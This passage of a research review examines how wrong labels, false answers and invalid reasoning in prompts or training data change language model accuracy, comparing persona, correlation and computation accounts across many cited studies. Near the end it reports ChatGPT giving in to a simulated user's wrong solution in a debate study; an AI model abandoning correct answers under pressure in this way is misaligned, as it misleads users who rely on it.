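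*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply published a few months later, supports this explanation. It reports tests of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, on 17 classification datasets. In the paper's set-up, each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points on average, or roughly 30 points when every label was wrong. The effect varied greatly between datasets. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. Labels mattered least on tasks where the models did poorly even with correct demonstrations.

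The scoring method also matters. Some results in the original study come from a "channel" method, which measures how probable the input text is given each label, rather than how probable each label is given the text. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports that wrong labels do less harm under this method. An average over many tasks and methods can therefore hide a large effect in cases where the model understands the task.

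### Absurd answers before an unrelated question

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tested something closer to the persona prediction. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate text should expect more falsehoods after reading some. They placed seven questions with absurd answers before unrelated tasks, such as classifying film reviews. According to these answers, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and people in the United States live for 10 years.

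Only one of the six models, the question-answering model UnifiedQA, lost much accuracy, falling from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the other five changed by between −2.8 and +3.2 points. Burns and colleagues concluded that most models are robust to a false prefix.

Neither result settles much. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the falsehoods may not have caused UnifiedQA's drop in accuracy. They also found that many of the model's most likely next tokens after the false prefix were numbers, which appeared in the prefix but were useless for judging a film review, so the model may simply have stopped doing the task.

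The robustness of the other models is also weak evidence. GPT-J was the only one of the six that is an ordinary next-token predictor, and even without the prefix it was right on only 56% of questions with two possible answers. That is barely better than guessing, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. The prefix is also an odd sign of unreliability, because it includes a question about the square root of a banana, and someone who answers that with "42" is probably joking.

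### Swapped labels and the critical layer

Wrong labels have a much clearer effect when they follow a pattern. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 demonstrations with consistently swapped labels. For example, every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The figures below are averages over 14 datasets.

| Model | Correct labels (% correct) | Swapped labels (% correct) | Swapped labels, later layers switched off (% correct) |
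|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2 | 42.0 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 65.5 | 37.4 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

To find out where the harm arises, Halawi and colleagues read off the network's answer after every layer, using the step that normally turns the last layer's output into a token. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations were right or wrong. From a point they call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct demonstrations but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, the split occurred between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

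Switching off the layers after the 16th restored about 10 of the 28 points that GPT-J had lost, and hardly affected its accuracy when the demonstrations were correct. The same kind of intervention restored less than a point in GPT-NeoX. Halting the computation early also helped the other models, including versions trained to follow instructions.

At least GPT-J, then, often comes closer to the right answer partway through its layers and moves away from it later. The persona account requires something like this, because on that account the model could have given the right answer but the imitated author would not. The pattern also fits the made-up arithmetic of Joshi and colleagues, where a network had both the true and the false answer available before it produced one. But a network that had merely learned to swap the labels might show the same pattern.

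Halawi and colleagues also tested less systematic errors. With GPT-J and 40 demonstrations, random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, and a mixture of half correct and half swapped labels lowered it by 12. On the two-author model, 20 wrong answers and 20 correct ones would leave no real doubt that the author is unreliable, so the mixture should have lowered accuracy about as much as 40 wrong answers did, but the loss was less than half as large. The persona account can explain this by allowing more kinds of author, since someone who is right half the time differs from someone who is always wrong, but it then predicts less in advance.

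### A new meaning for the labels

The model may treat swapped labels as a convention of the prompt rather than as mistakes, and correctly use "negative" to mean what people usually call positive.

A model imitating a careless author would perform about as badly as guessing, while one following a new labelling convention could score far below chance. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the demonstrations for a set of two-label tasks. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the model from the trigger-phrase experiments, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model can be wrong that often on two-label tasks only if it usually recognises the right label and gives the other one. Smaller models barely changed their answers, and none of the original GPT-3 models fell clearly below chance.

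Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Large models still did the tasks well, so they can learn from demonstrations which label goes with which kind of input. Since "foo" is neither a true nor a false description of a film review, learning this doesn't involve judging the author's reliability.

Training models to follow instructions made them rely more on the labels' usual meanings. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of base PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-trained versions never did worse than guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the flipped label 51.6% of the time on film reviews, about the rate expected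 from guessing.

Halawi and colleagues argue that a new convention can't be the whole explanation. In one test, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". If the model had been learning arbitrary labels, its provisional answers should have followed the same pattern with either pair. But the early layers gave the right answer more often than chance only with the real words. This shows that the early layers use the words' ordinary meaning, though the later layers could still apply a new convention.

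The drops in accuracy from random labels are better evidence, because random labels contain no convention to learn. But they are still ambiguous, because random labels also give the model less information about the ordinary task, which could lower its accuracy without the model inferring anything about the author.

GPT-J's errors suggest that it learned a convention from the demonstrations. In tasks with more than two labels, it chose the specific wrong label that the demonstrations had used for that kind of input twice as often after 40 demonstrations as at the start. If it were imitating someone generally unreliable, its errors should have been spread more evenly over the wrong labels.

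### Attention heads that copy labels

Halawi and colleagues also identified attention heads that contribute to the effect. An attention head is a component of the network that passes information from earlier tokens to the current position. The researchers used a toy task to find heads that attend to the labels of earlier inputs of the same kind as the new one. In this task, the demonstrations labelled vegetables such as tomato and garlic as "sport". When the next word was "beet", these heads attended to the earlier "sport" labels and made "sport" more likely as the answer.

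They selected the five GPT-J heads that did this most strongly, about 1% of the total, and removed them. Over the 14 real datasets, this reduced the gap between correct and swapped demonstrations by an average of 38.9%, with only a small loss after correct demonstrations. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy task, so these heads evidently have a similar effect in many tasks.

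These heads retrieve the labels that the prompt gave to similar inputs. They can do this without estimating how reliable the author is, and they might even be how the network learns a new convention. However, they explain well under half of the gap on average, and less when the labels are inconsistent. Removing the heads closed only about 15% of the gap when half of the labels were correct. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other components, so the rest of the effect could come from more copying or from something else.

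### Wrong answers to unrelated questions

A preregistered experiment with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tested the persona account better, by using wrong answers that the model couldn't reuse. Each question offered a choice of two words, such as "red" or "blue" for the color of apples. Up to ten other questions came before the last one, each with the wrong word as the assistant's answer. Copying "blue" doesn't help with a question about something else, so a head that copies labels can't produce the next error.

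The experimenter combined these conversations with ten versions of the system prompt and ran each combination 100 times. For seven versions, the error rate on the last question exceeded 10% only after at least three wrong answers, and reached about 70% after ten. One of the seven told the model that it always answers correctly. Four others told it that it had an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000, and the claimed IQ did not significantly affect how quickly errors increased.

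The experimenter had first published very different results. A programming mistake had put the earlier wrong answers into the conversation as system messages, which normally carry standing instructions, instead of as the assistant's own replies. In that version, the model made errors less than 15% of the time, however many wrong answers came first, unless the prompt explicitly told it to answer incorrectly. The questions and wrong answers were of the same kind in both versions, and the results differed because the wrong answers were attributed to a different speaker.

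The persona account predicts this result. An assistant that has made ten mistakes will probably make another, but someone else's mistakes are weak evidence of how the assistant will answer. A model that simply continued false text with more false text should have made errors in both versions.

This evidence is limited because the comparison came from a bug rather than a planned control, and it involves a single post-trained model. The model may also have ignored the system message because one rarely appears in place of an answer. Berczi and colleagues found that formatting tags alone could switch an identity on and off, so the label "assistant" may mark which earlier text to continue. The result shows that the label matters, but it doesn't establish that the model estimates how reliable the speaker is.

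The model may also have been obeying an implied instruction. A user who keeps asking easy questions and never objects to wrong answers might be playing a game in which the assistant is supposed to be wrong. GPT-3.5 could follow such a rule, because it was wrong more than 95% of the time when the system prompt told it to be. But if wrong answers worked as instructions, they should have worked at least as well in system messages. Errors also rose despite a prompt that called for correct answers, which counts against this reading. Neither point is decisive, since a model may learn what a user wants mainly from the replies the user has already accepted.

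### Why the errors increase so slowly

In the worked example, the probability of an unreliable author jumps from 11% to 95% between the first and third wrong answers. GPT-3.5's errors increased much more slowly. A stronger initial belief in a reliable author can't explain the difference, because it would delay the jump without making it more gradual. For a more gradual rise, each wrong answer has to be weaker evidence of an unreliable author than it is in the worked example.

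We can estimate how much weaker. If we assume that the error rate equals the probability that the author is unreliable, a rise from 10% after three wrong answers to 70% after ten moves the odds from 1:9 to 7:3. That is a 21-fold increase over seven answers, or a factor of about 1.5 per answer, compared with 12 in the example. If we take this literally, a reliable author would have to be wrong about two-thirds as often as an unreliable one, on questions as easy as the colour of apples.

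The model therefore doesn't seem to update as the two-author example suggests, at least not if it treats each answer as separate evidence. But the published curve is an average over prompts with different questions, so it would rise gradually even if the model switched abruptly after three wrong answers in some conversations and after nine in others. Extending individual conversations one answer at a time could show whether the change within each is gradual or abrupt.

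The prompts that asked for consistency raised the error rate much more sharply. One of them told the model to be correct if its previous answer was correct and incorrect if it was incorrect. With that prompt, the error rate exceeded 90% after four wrong answers. GPT-3.5 could evidently recognise the wrong answers as wrong, so a failure to notice them can't explain why errors rose slowly under the other prompts.

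A related test with GPT-4 fits the persona account less well. The prompt listed up to 1,024 false sums, such as 6 + 3 = 10, followed by one to complete. GPT-4's error rate rose as the list grew to 32 false sums, fell up to 128, then rose again, but never exceeded 38%. After a thousand false sums, the next one is almost certain to be false too, yet GPT-4 usually gave the right answer. Unlike the two-word questions, the sums had no obvious rule for producing the next error and no speaker who was plainly the assistant. In a few cases, instead of completing the sum, GPT-4 began to comment that the sequence didn't follow a pattern.

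### Buggy code and more recent models

Programmers may meet the same problem in practice. Halawi and colleagues cite earlier work in which Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, was more likely to produce poor or insecure code when the prompt contained such code. Codex could have been imitating an unskilled programmer, but it could also have been copying. As they point out, an inexperienced programmer may use the same wrong method name throughout a file, and the model only has to repeat it.

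Newer experiments with code have the same ambiguity. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming problems that each model had failed on its first attempt. When the conversation already contained five wrong solutions from the assistant, accuracy on the next attempt was 36% lower on average than without them. When the user suggested a wrong solution, accuracy was 45% lower. On spatial reasoning problems, the corresponding losses were 37% and 39%.

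Unlike in the GPT-3.5 experiment, it made little difference here who had made the mistake. But the wrong answers were to the same question the model had to solve, so it could accept or repeat them without inferring how reliable anyone was. Nam and colleagues also tested seven small open models by repeating a random wrong option ten times before a multiple-choice question. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the repeated option, one of three wrong ones, between 75% and 99% of the time. Correct solutions in the conversation also made models explore fewer alternatives, which suggests that they repeat what they have seen whether or not it is right.

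Wrong text in a prompt can hurt a model's performance even when the model labels it wrong. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes tests on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24, in which the prompt contained a wrong draft solution. Some responses explicitly and correctly labeled the draft wrong. Even in these, GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than it did without a draft, while models from the Nemotron family partly recovered and sometimes did better than without one.

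Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a test in which earlier errors were harder to copy. The prompt listed common words and assigned each a number. On every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier replies with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They then measured accuracy on the hundredth turn, counting a reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

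The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect after a history without errors, but they also got worse as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model which predicts the most likely continuation drifts towards a personality that makes errors, which is close to the persona account. Another possible explanation is that each new total depends on the old one, so a history that doesn't add up may confuse a model about what to add the next number to. A model that noticed a wrong total and corrected it also seems to be scored as mistaken.

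Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Models without such training were still affected when given ordinary chain-of-thought prompts. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task more than to produce a likely continuation. Or the models may treat each turn separately, since their earlier working is no longer in the conversation and their new working doesn't refer to their earlier answers.

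According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models are much more likely to signal a correction when an error comes from outside than when the same kind of error is in their own output. On problems based on GSM8K, correction phrases were 179.5% more common for external errors. This fits the idea that a model keeps writing as the character who has just made a mistake. But the paper links the failure to self-correct to a lack of training examples in which writers correct their own mistakes, and that would produce the same result even if the model inferred nothing about the writer.

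### From wrong answers to step-by-step prompts

The GPT-3.5 and running-total experiments make it plausible that models shown a series of mistakes go on to make more, beyond copying particular answers. This doesn't show that "Let's think step by step" works by suggesting a reliable author. As with stated roles, evidence that the author is unreliable can change the error rate much more than evidence that the author is reliable. In the worked example, three wrong answers raise the error rate from about 6% to 57%, while complete certainty that the author is reliable would lower it only to 5%.

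The wrong-answer experiments also mostly use questions that the model can answer correctly without steps, so adopting an unreliable persona only requires replacing a right answer with a wrong one. But the trigger phrase helps most on problems where the model's direct answer is usually wrong, so the model may have no right answer to choose when it adopts a reliable persona.

In tests by Jerry Wei and colleagues, wrong labels in the demonstrations lowered text-davinci-002's score by 68 points, so the model was highly sensitive to the answers in its prompt. Yet on MultiArith, eight examples with correct answers but no rationales had helped the same model far less than the trigger phrase did.

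Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn. When it had to answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six, even with the list of numbers and exact instructions. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason in writing, handled more than 100.

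## What happens when the examples contain wrong reasoning

A demonstration can contain bad steps even when its final answer is right. If such demonstrations help the model almost as much as sound ones, valid reasoning in the prompt can't be the main reason demonstrations help.

On the persona account, bad reasoning in the examples should lower accuracy, because careful authors don't write it. But the examples' final answers are right, and with the figures from the last section, each right answer multiplies the odds that the author is reliable by about 2.4. A bad rationale with a right answer therefore lowers those odds only if unreliable authors write bad rationales more than 2.4 times as often as reliable ones do. That seems a safe assumption for blatant nonsense, provided that the model can distinguish it from sound reasoning.

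The correlation account predicts only a small loss of accuracy as long as the text still reads like a worked solution. On the computation account, accuracy depends on the steps the model writes for the new question, so it should hold up if those steps are sound and fall if the model copies the examples' bad reasoning. The account doesn't predict which will happen, so a proper test requires checking the model's own steps as well as its score.

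### Invalid steps that reach the right answer

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote eight arithmetic demonstrations by hand so that the steps no longer led to the answer. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39 left. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah. It then adds 10 and 35 to get 45, and subtracts 6, a number that nothing in the question explains, to get 39.

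They also damaged the valid rationales in other ways. The incoherent versions had their numbers and sentences in the wrong order, so a result could appear before the quantities it came from. The irrelevant versions described a different problem, so the question about chocolates was followed by a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair. The table gives the percentage of 800 GSM8K questions that each model answered correctly. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google had trained on worked solutions to similar problems.

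| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without rationales | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid rationales | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid rationales | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Incoherent rationales | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant rationales | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

When the demonstrations contained invalid rationales, text-davinci-002 kept 81% of its score, but only 73% of its gain over answers without rationales. When it reached the right answer, its steps were almost always sound. On average, its rationales contained 39.8% of the intermediate numbers in the reference solutions, compared with 43.9% after valid demonstrations. The model had not copied the invalid reasoning, and the computation account predicts a small loss in that case.

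Seven of the eight invalid demonstrations have the right answer, including the chocolates example, which still ends in 39, so this is not a test of wrong answers. The eighth, about golf balls, ends in 37 instead of 33, probably by accident. Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require two or more facts to answer. Two of the four invalid demonstrations there have wrong answers. text-davinci-002's F1 score was 45.2 with valid demonstrations, 39.4 with invalid ones and 20.6 without rationales. The study doesn't separate the effect of the two wrong answers from the effect of the bad steps.

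The nine-point loss on GSM8K also needs explaining. Only the valid prompt succeeded on 134 questions, and only the invalid prompt on 62, a split too uneven to put down to chance. On the persona account, the loss could come from imitating a less reliable author. The errors fit this reasonably well, since most were misreadings, missing steps and calculation slips that a careless person might make. But the model made the same kinds of errors, in similar proportions, on questions where only the valid prompt failed.

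Wang and colleagues think that the model learned to reason in pretraining and that the demonstrations mainly show it the expected form of an answer, with ordered steps about the question. If so, invalid demonstrations are only slightly worse examples of that form. The results for stronger models support this view, since text-davinci-003 lost only 3 points and Flan-PaLM lost none. If models inferred the author's competence from the reasoning, we might expect stronger ones to detect the errors more often and lose more. A defender of the persona account could reply that training had already led Flan-PaLM to imitate a competent author, whatever the demonstrations contained. Cheng and colleagues found that even good demonstrations no longer noticeably help strong models on GSM8K, so repeating the experiment on current models would reveal little.

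The irrelevant rationales are a problem for the correlation account. They read like worked solutions, yet text-davinci-002 did worse with them than with examples that gave only answers. In a sample of 20 rationales that the model wrote, 15 were irrelevant to the question, and many were about cats and dogs or passengers and buses. This time the model did imitate the examples, and steps about another problem couldn't lead to the answer.

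Using examples from a different subject doesn't by itself have this effect. Yang and colleagues put demonstrations from other tasks, such as coin flips, before GSM8K questions. The models still worked on the arithmetic, and some of these prompts did nearly as well as arithmetic examples. Each rationale in those prompts answered its own question, whereas every example in Wang and colleagues' irrelevant version showed the model that a rationale need not be about the question.

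### The same test on harder tasks

Critics objected that findings of this kind came from a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded by testing Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which language models had not yet beaten the average human rater. For each task, they wrote three demonstrations with invalid reasoning but correct final answers. In one, tomorrow is 11/12/2019 and the question is what the date was a year ago. The rationale wrongly gives today's date as 11/12/2018, then gives the correct answer, 11/11/2018, which doesn't follow.

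On average, Codex did almost as well with invalid rationales as with valid ones, and better than with answers alone. The pattern varied widely between tasks, and no type of prompt was best on all of them.

Some useful guidance survived in the prompts whose reasoning Schaeffer and colleagues call completely illogical. The example about logical expressions correctly explains that brackets come first and that "not" comes before "and" and "or", but then claims that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. A model could follow the correct rules and ignore the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested only one model and one set of invalid prompts.

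Preparing the prompts revealed that published demonstrations for three of the tasks already contained errors. In one, −61 times −3 was given as 123 instead of 183. The demonstrations' writers confirmed the mistakes. Some of the earlier gains credited to valid reasoning therefore came from prompts with invalid steps.

### Mistakes with a label, and mistakes by the model

A prompt can also include bad reasoning as an example of what to avoid. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 four demonstrations, each with a correct explanation followed by one labeled "Wrong Explanation". A program produced the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers and names in the correct ones. In one example, the correct answer is that James writes 624 pages of letters a year, but the wrong explanation gives 12, so this prompt does contain wrong final answers.

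Contrastive prompts raised accuracy from 69.2% with ordinary rationales to 79.0% on GSM8K, and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle. This fits easily with the persona account, because someone who points out mistakes is probably a careful author. But the contrastive prompts also contained twice as many explanations, and the ordinary rationales may have been a weak baseline. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, ordinary rationales scored 67.2%, below the 69.3% for demonstrations with answers alone. In *Contextual Drag*, by contrast, GPT-OSS-20B did much worse after a wrong draft, even when it had correctly labelled the draft wrong.

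Mistakes in demonstrations are more natural when models write the demonstrations themselves. In *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 invent and solve five example problems for each GSM8K question, then answer the question with those examples in the prompt. It scored 77.0%, compared with 77.4% with human-written demonstrations. They then checked the examples behind 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. All five examples were correct for 13 of the right answers but only 2 of the wrong ones. All five were incorrect for 3 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones.

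If these proportions held for the whole dataset, the model would be right about 96% of the time after five correct examples and about 63% of the time after five incorrect ones. The second figure is based on nine cases, and the comparison doesn't show that the bad examples caused the errors. The model wrote the examples to resemble the question, so a hard question would tend to lead to both bad examples and a wrong answer. When the model succeeded despite bad examples, the mistakes in them were usually arithmetic errors, badly posed questions or wrongly extracted answers, and seldom errors of logic.

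### Where false steps do serious harm

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, found much larger losses, although every final answer in their demonstrations was right. They inserted extra statements into sound rationales. One task was addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8. To add 86 and 57, a sound rationale first adds 6 and 7 to get 13, then converts 13 to base 9, which gives 4 with 1 to carry. The inaccurate version inserts "13 + 8 = 21" and continues as if the line weren't there. Other versions inserted true but irrelevant statements, such as the names of the oceans.

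The table shows GPT-3.5's percentage accuracy with three demonstrations. In the base-9 task, "few" means that about 2 of 10 statements were inserted, and "many" means about 6 of 14.

| Task | No examples | Clean rationales | Few inaccurate statements | Many inaccurate statements | Many irrelevant statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 23.2 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| Commands into action sequences | 8.8 | 32.7 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
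| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 41.4 |

In base 9, false statements in the examples lowered accuracy far more than irrelevant ones, so the presence of extra text can't explain the whole drop. The persona account predicts this difference, since a person can ramble and still reason well. The computation account can also explain it if the model copied the examples and added similar statements to its own working, because "5 + 9 = 14" could lead to a wrong sum, while a remark about oceans could not.

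On the base-9 task, increasing the number of demonstrations from one to five lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 5.7% when the rationales contained many inaccurate statements. With clean rationales, the same increase raised accuracy from 24.8% to 50.5%.

GPT-3.5 needed the demonstrations more for base 9 addition than the model in Wang and colleagues' experiment did for its problems. Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 could solve many GSM8K problems with only a trigger phrase, so it could work through a problem without following a bad example. GPT-3.5 could hardly add in base 9 without examples and had to learn the procedure from the prompt. But this difference doesn't explain the result on the family relations task, where GPT-3.5 scored 40.0% without examples and 28.3% with demonstrations that contained many false statements. Either imitation of a poor reasoner or copying could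 explain that drop.

Zhou and colleagues also tested sound steps followed by wrong answers, by swapping the answers among the three clean demonstrations. Accuracy in base 9 fell from 46.4% to 35.7%, a much smaller loss than even a few false statements caused. If the model's estimate of how careful the author was depended mainly on the final answers, the swap should have caused the larger loss.

Yang and colleagues tested small open models with up to 40 demonstrations. Some prompts paired correct rationales with wrong answers, and others paired wrong rationales with correct answers. With four or five demonstrations, neither fault made much difference, as in the earlier studies. With 40, either one roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on a set of questions about dates.

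That gradual build-up is what we would expect if each bad example were weak evidence about the author. But the false rationales for GSM8K also followed a consistent rule, swapping plus signs with minus signs and multiplication with division. A model could learn the swap from the examples and then subtract where it should add. Accuracy fell fastest on the coin-flip task, where the false answers exchanged "yes" and "no", and the model seems to have learned to reverse the labels.

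The models' confidence in the tokens they generated also fell after either kind of false example. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had detected the errors. That would meet one condition of the persona account, but confidence would also fall if the prompt's pattern conflicted with what the models learned in pretraining.

Copying can lower accuracy even when the examples contain no mistakes and nothing in them suggests an unreliable author. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copied intermediate steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from demonstrations whose wording resembled the question. One demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18, and the model reused that split on a question about divisibility by 22, where it didn't apply.

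### Training on solutions with wrong answers

The most recent evidence on bad reasoning comes from training one model on solutions that another model wrote. Developers usually remove the solutions with wrong answers before training, but several groups have kept only those.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They used correct solutions, an equal number with wrong answers, and correct solutions they had damaged in various ways. They report scores averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

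| Training solutions | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Two-thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5 |

Solutions with wrong answers produced two-thirds of the gain. Most of the remaining difference comes from one 30-question contest, where the model solved 9 questions instead of 12, so that difference could be partly noise. Shuffling the steps removed the whole gain, even though the individual steps were still sound and the vocabulary hadn't changed.

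After training on examples with deleted steps, the model used reasoning words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its score fell. This is even clearer evidence that a model can adopt the style of careful reasoning without the benefit. A defender of the correlation account could say that the training itself weakened the association between that style and correct answers.

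In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that training on wrong answers reduced performance even less. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones, and trained separate models on each set. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy, and 94.7% of the gain, of those trained on correct ones. On science, general knowledge and programming, the average difference was about a point.

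The models improved even on the problems whose incorrect solutions they had been trained on, whereas a model that had memorised the wrong answers should have got worse. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 13.1% of these problems before training. It solved 34.6% after training on incorrect solutions and 36.4% after training on correct ones.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared solutions by people with solutions by a larger language model. On MATH, small models learned more from the larger model's solutions, including those with wrong answers, than from correct human ones. We would expect the reverse if the author's reliability mattered most. Chandra and colleagues suggest that another model's text is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the small models would write themselves. Training on the human solutions also worked better after a language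 model paraphrased them.

Whether the training examples were correct mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The three models solved 16% to 21% of the puzzles after training on failed attempts and 34% to 38% after training on successful ones. They solved hardly any before training, so training on failed attempts still helped.

Comparisons of this kind are also hard to interpret because wrong solutions may come from harder problems and contain longer working. *Hint Tuning* (2026) argues that keeping only correct solutions removes many of the long attempts at hard problems. Only 421 of the 1,000 solutions in its collection were correct, and these varied far less in length than the full set. In a set of wrong solutions, the harder problems and longer working could make up for some of the damage from the errors.

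Solutions with correct answers can contain bad steps too, especially on long problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained only on valid rationales for school arithmetic wrote invalid ones for longer problems. Its rationale was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems requiring 15 operations, and for 31.6% on problems requiring 23.

### Why training is a different test

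Examples in a prompt give the model evidence about the text it is continuing without changing its weights. A prompt full of mistakes could therefore make the model continue as an unreliable speaker. Training on the same mistakes does change the weights, but the test prompt then contains no bad examples, so there might be no sign of an unreliable speaker for the model to continue.

Training also works on every token. If a slip spoils 50 tokens of a 1,000-token solution, training on that solution makes all 1,000 more probable, including the 950 in sound steps. Slips vary between solutions, so they tend to cancel out, while the habits that the solutions share become stronger. This could explain why Li and colleagues' model tolerated random values for half of the digits but collapsed when all of them were random. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found that models tolerate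 many isolated miscalculations in training data but few errors that corrupt all the later steps.

Training can also give a model a new skill, while a prompt can only draw on what the model can already do. Yu and colleagues think the skill in this case is mostly a way of working through problems. They trained models only on problems the models could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and the models still improved on other problems.

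The training results still bear on the persona account because, on that account, training on text by unreliable authors should make the model expect such authors more often. Something like this happened when Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on untruthful answers, but those answers were common misconceptions that the model could probably recognise. Yu and colleagues' base model could solve only 13.1% of the training problems, so it may have been unable to tell that the solutions were wrong. A person who works through a hard problem and slips near the end is also a reasonable author to imitate on an easier one.

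### The missing experiment

None of the studies here tests a prompt in which the same speaker gives fluent, plausible reasoning and always reaches a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues came closest in 2022, with a version of their prompt that changed only the numbers in the rationales. In the rationale for the question about 32 and 42 chocolates, Leah has 19 and her sister has 31, and subtracting 29 from the total leaves 21. The arithmetic is correct and the text reads normally, but all eight answers are wrong for the questions asked.

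With this prompt, text-davinci-002 scored 27.5%, compared with 15.4% for bare answers and 48.5% for valid rationales. The newer text-davinci-003 dropped only from 54.5% to 47.2%. The drop in text-davinci-002's score need not come from imitating an unreliable author, because the model also learned to leave out more of the numbers in the question. Its rationales used fewer than 60% of them, compared with about 80% in most of the other conditions.

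Plausible wrong reasoning from another speaker can sway a model. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, had ChatGPT debate a simulated user who argued for a wrong solution. They ran two conversations for each GSM8K question that ChatGPT had answered correctly, and for 41.6% of these questions it agreed to a wrong answer in at least one conversation. But the user was arguing about the same question ChatGPT was answering, so ChatGPT could give in without estimating how reliable its own reasoning was.

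| Condition | Result | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid steps, nearly all answers right (Wang and colleagues) | 39.5% on GSM8K, against 48.5% with valid steps | Computation or correlation |
| Rationales about another problem (Wang and colleagues) | 11.0%, below bare answers | Computation |
| Fluent steps with the wrong numbers, all answers wrong (Wang and colleagues) | 27.5% | Unclear, because the model also ignored the question's numbers |
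| Invalid steps on 23 harder tasks, answers right (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Close behind valid steps on average | Computation or correlation |
| Mistakes labelled as wrong, some with wrong answers (Chia and colleagues) | GSM8K rises from 69.2% to 79.0% | Persona, weakly |
| The model's own faulty examples (Li, Wang and Li) | More common before wrong answers | Unclear, because hard questions could cause both |
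| Many false statements, answers right (Zhou and colleagues) | Base-9 addition falls from 46.4% to 6.0% | Persona, or computation if the model copies the steps |
| 40 examples with false steps or false answers (Yang and colleagues) | GSM8K accuracy roughly halves | Persona, or copying |
| Training on solutions with wrong answers (Yu and colleagues) | 97.7% of the accuracy from correct solutions | Computation, if most steps are sound |
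| Training on shuffled steps (Li and colleagues) | 56.1%, against 66.3% with the steps in order | Computation |
| **Missing:** fluent, plausible reasoning in the prompt by the same speaker, always with a wrong answer | No result in these studies | Open |

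## How the accounts could be told apart

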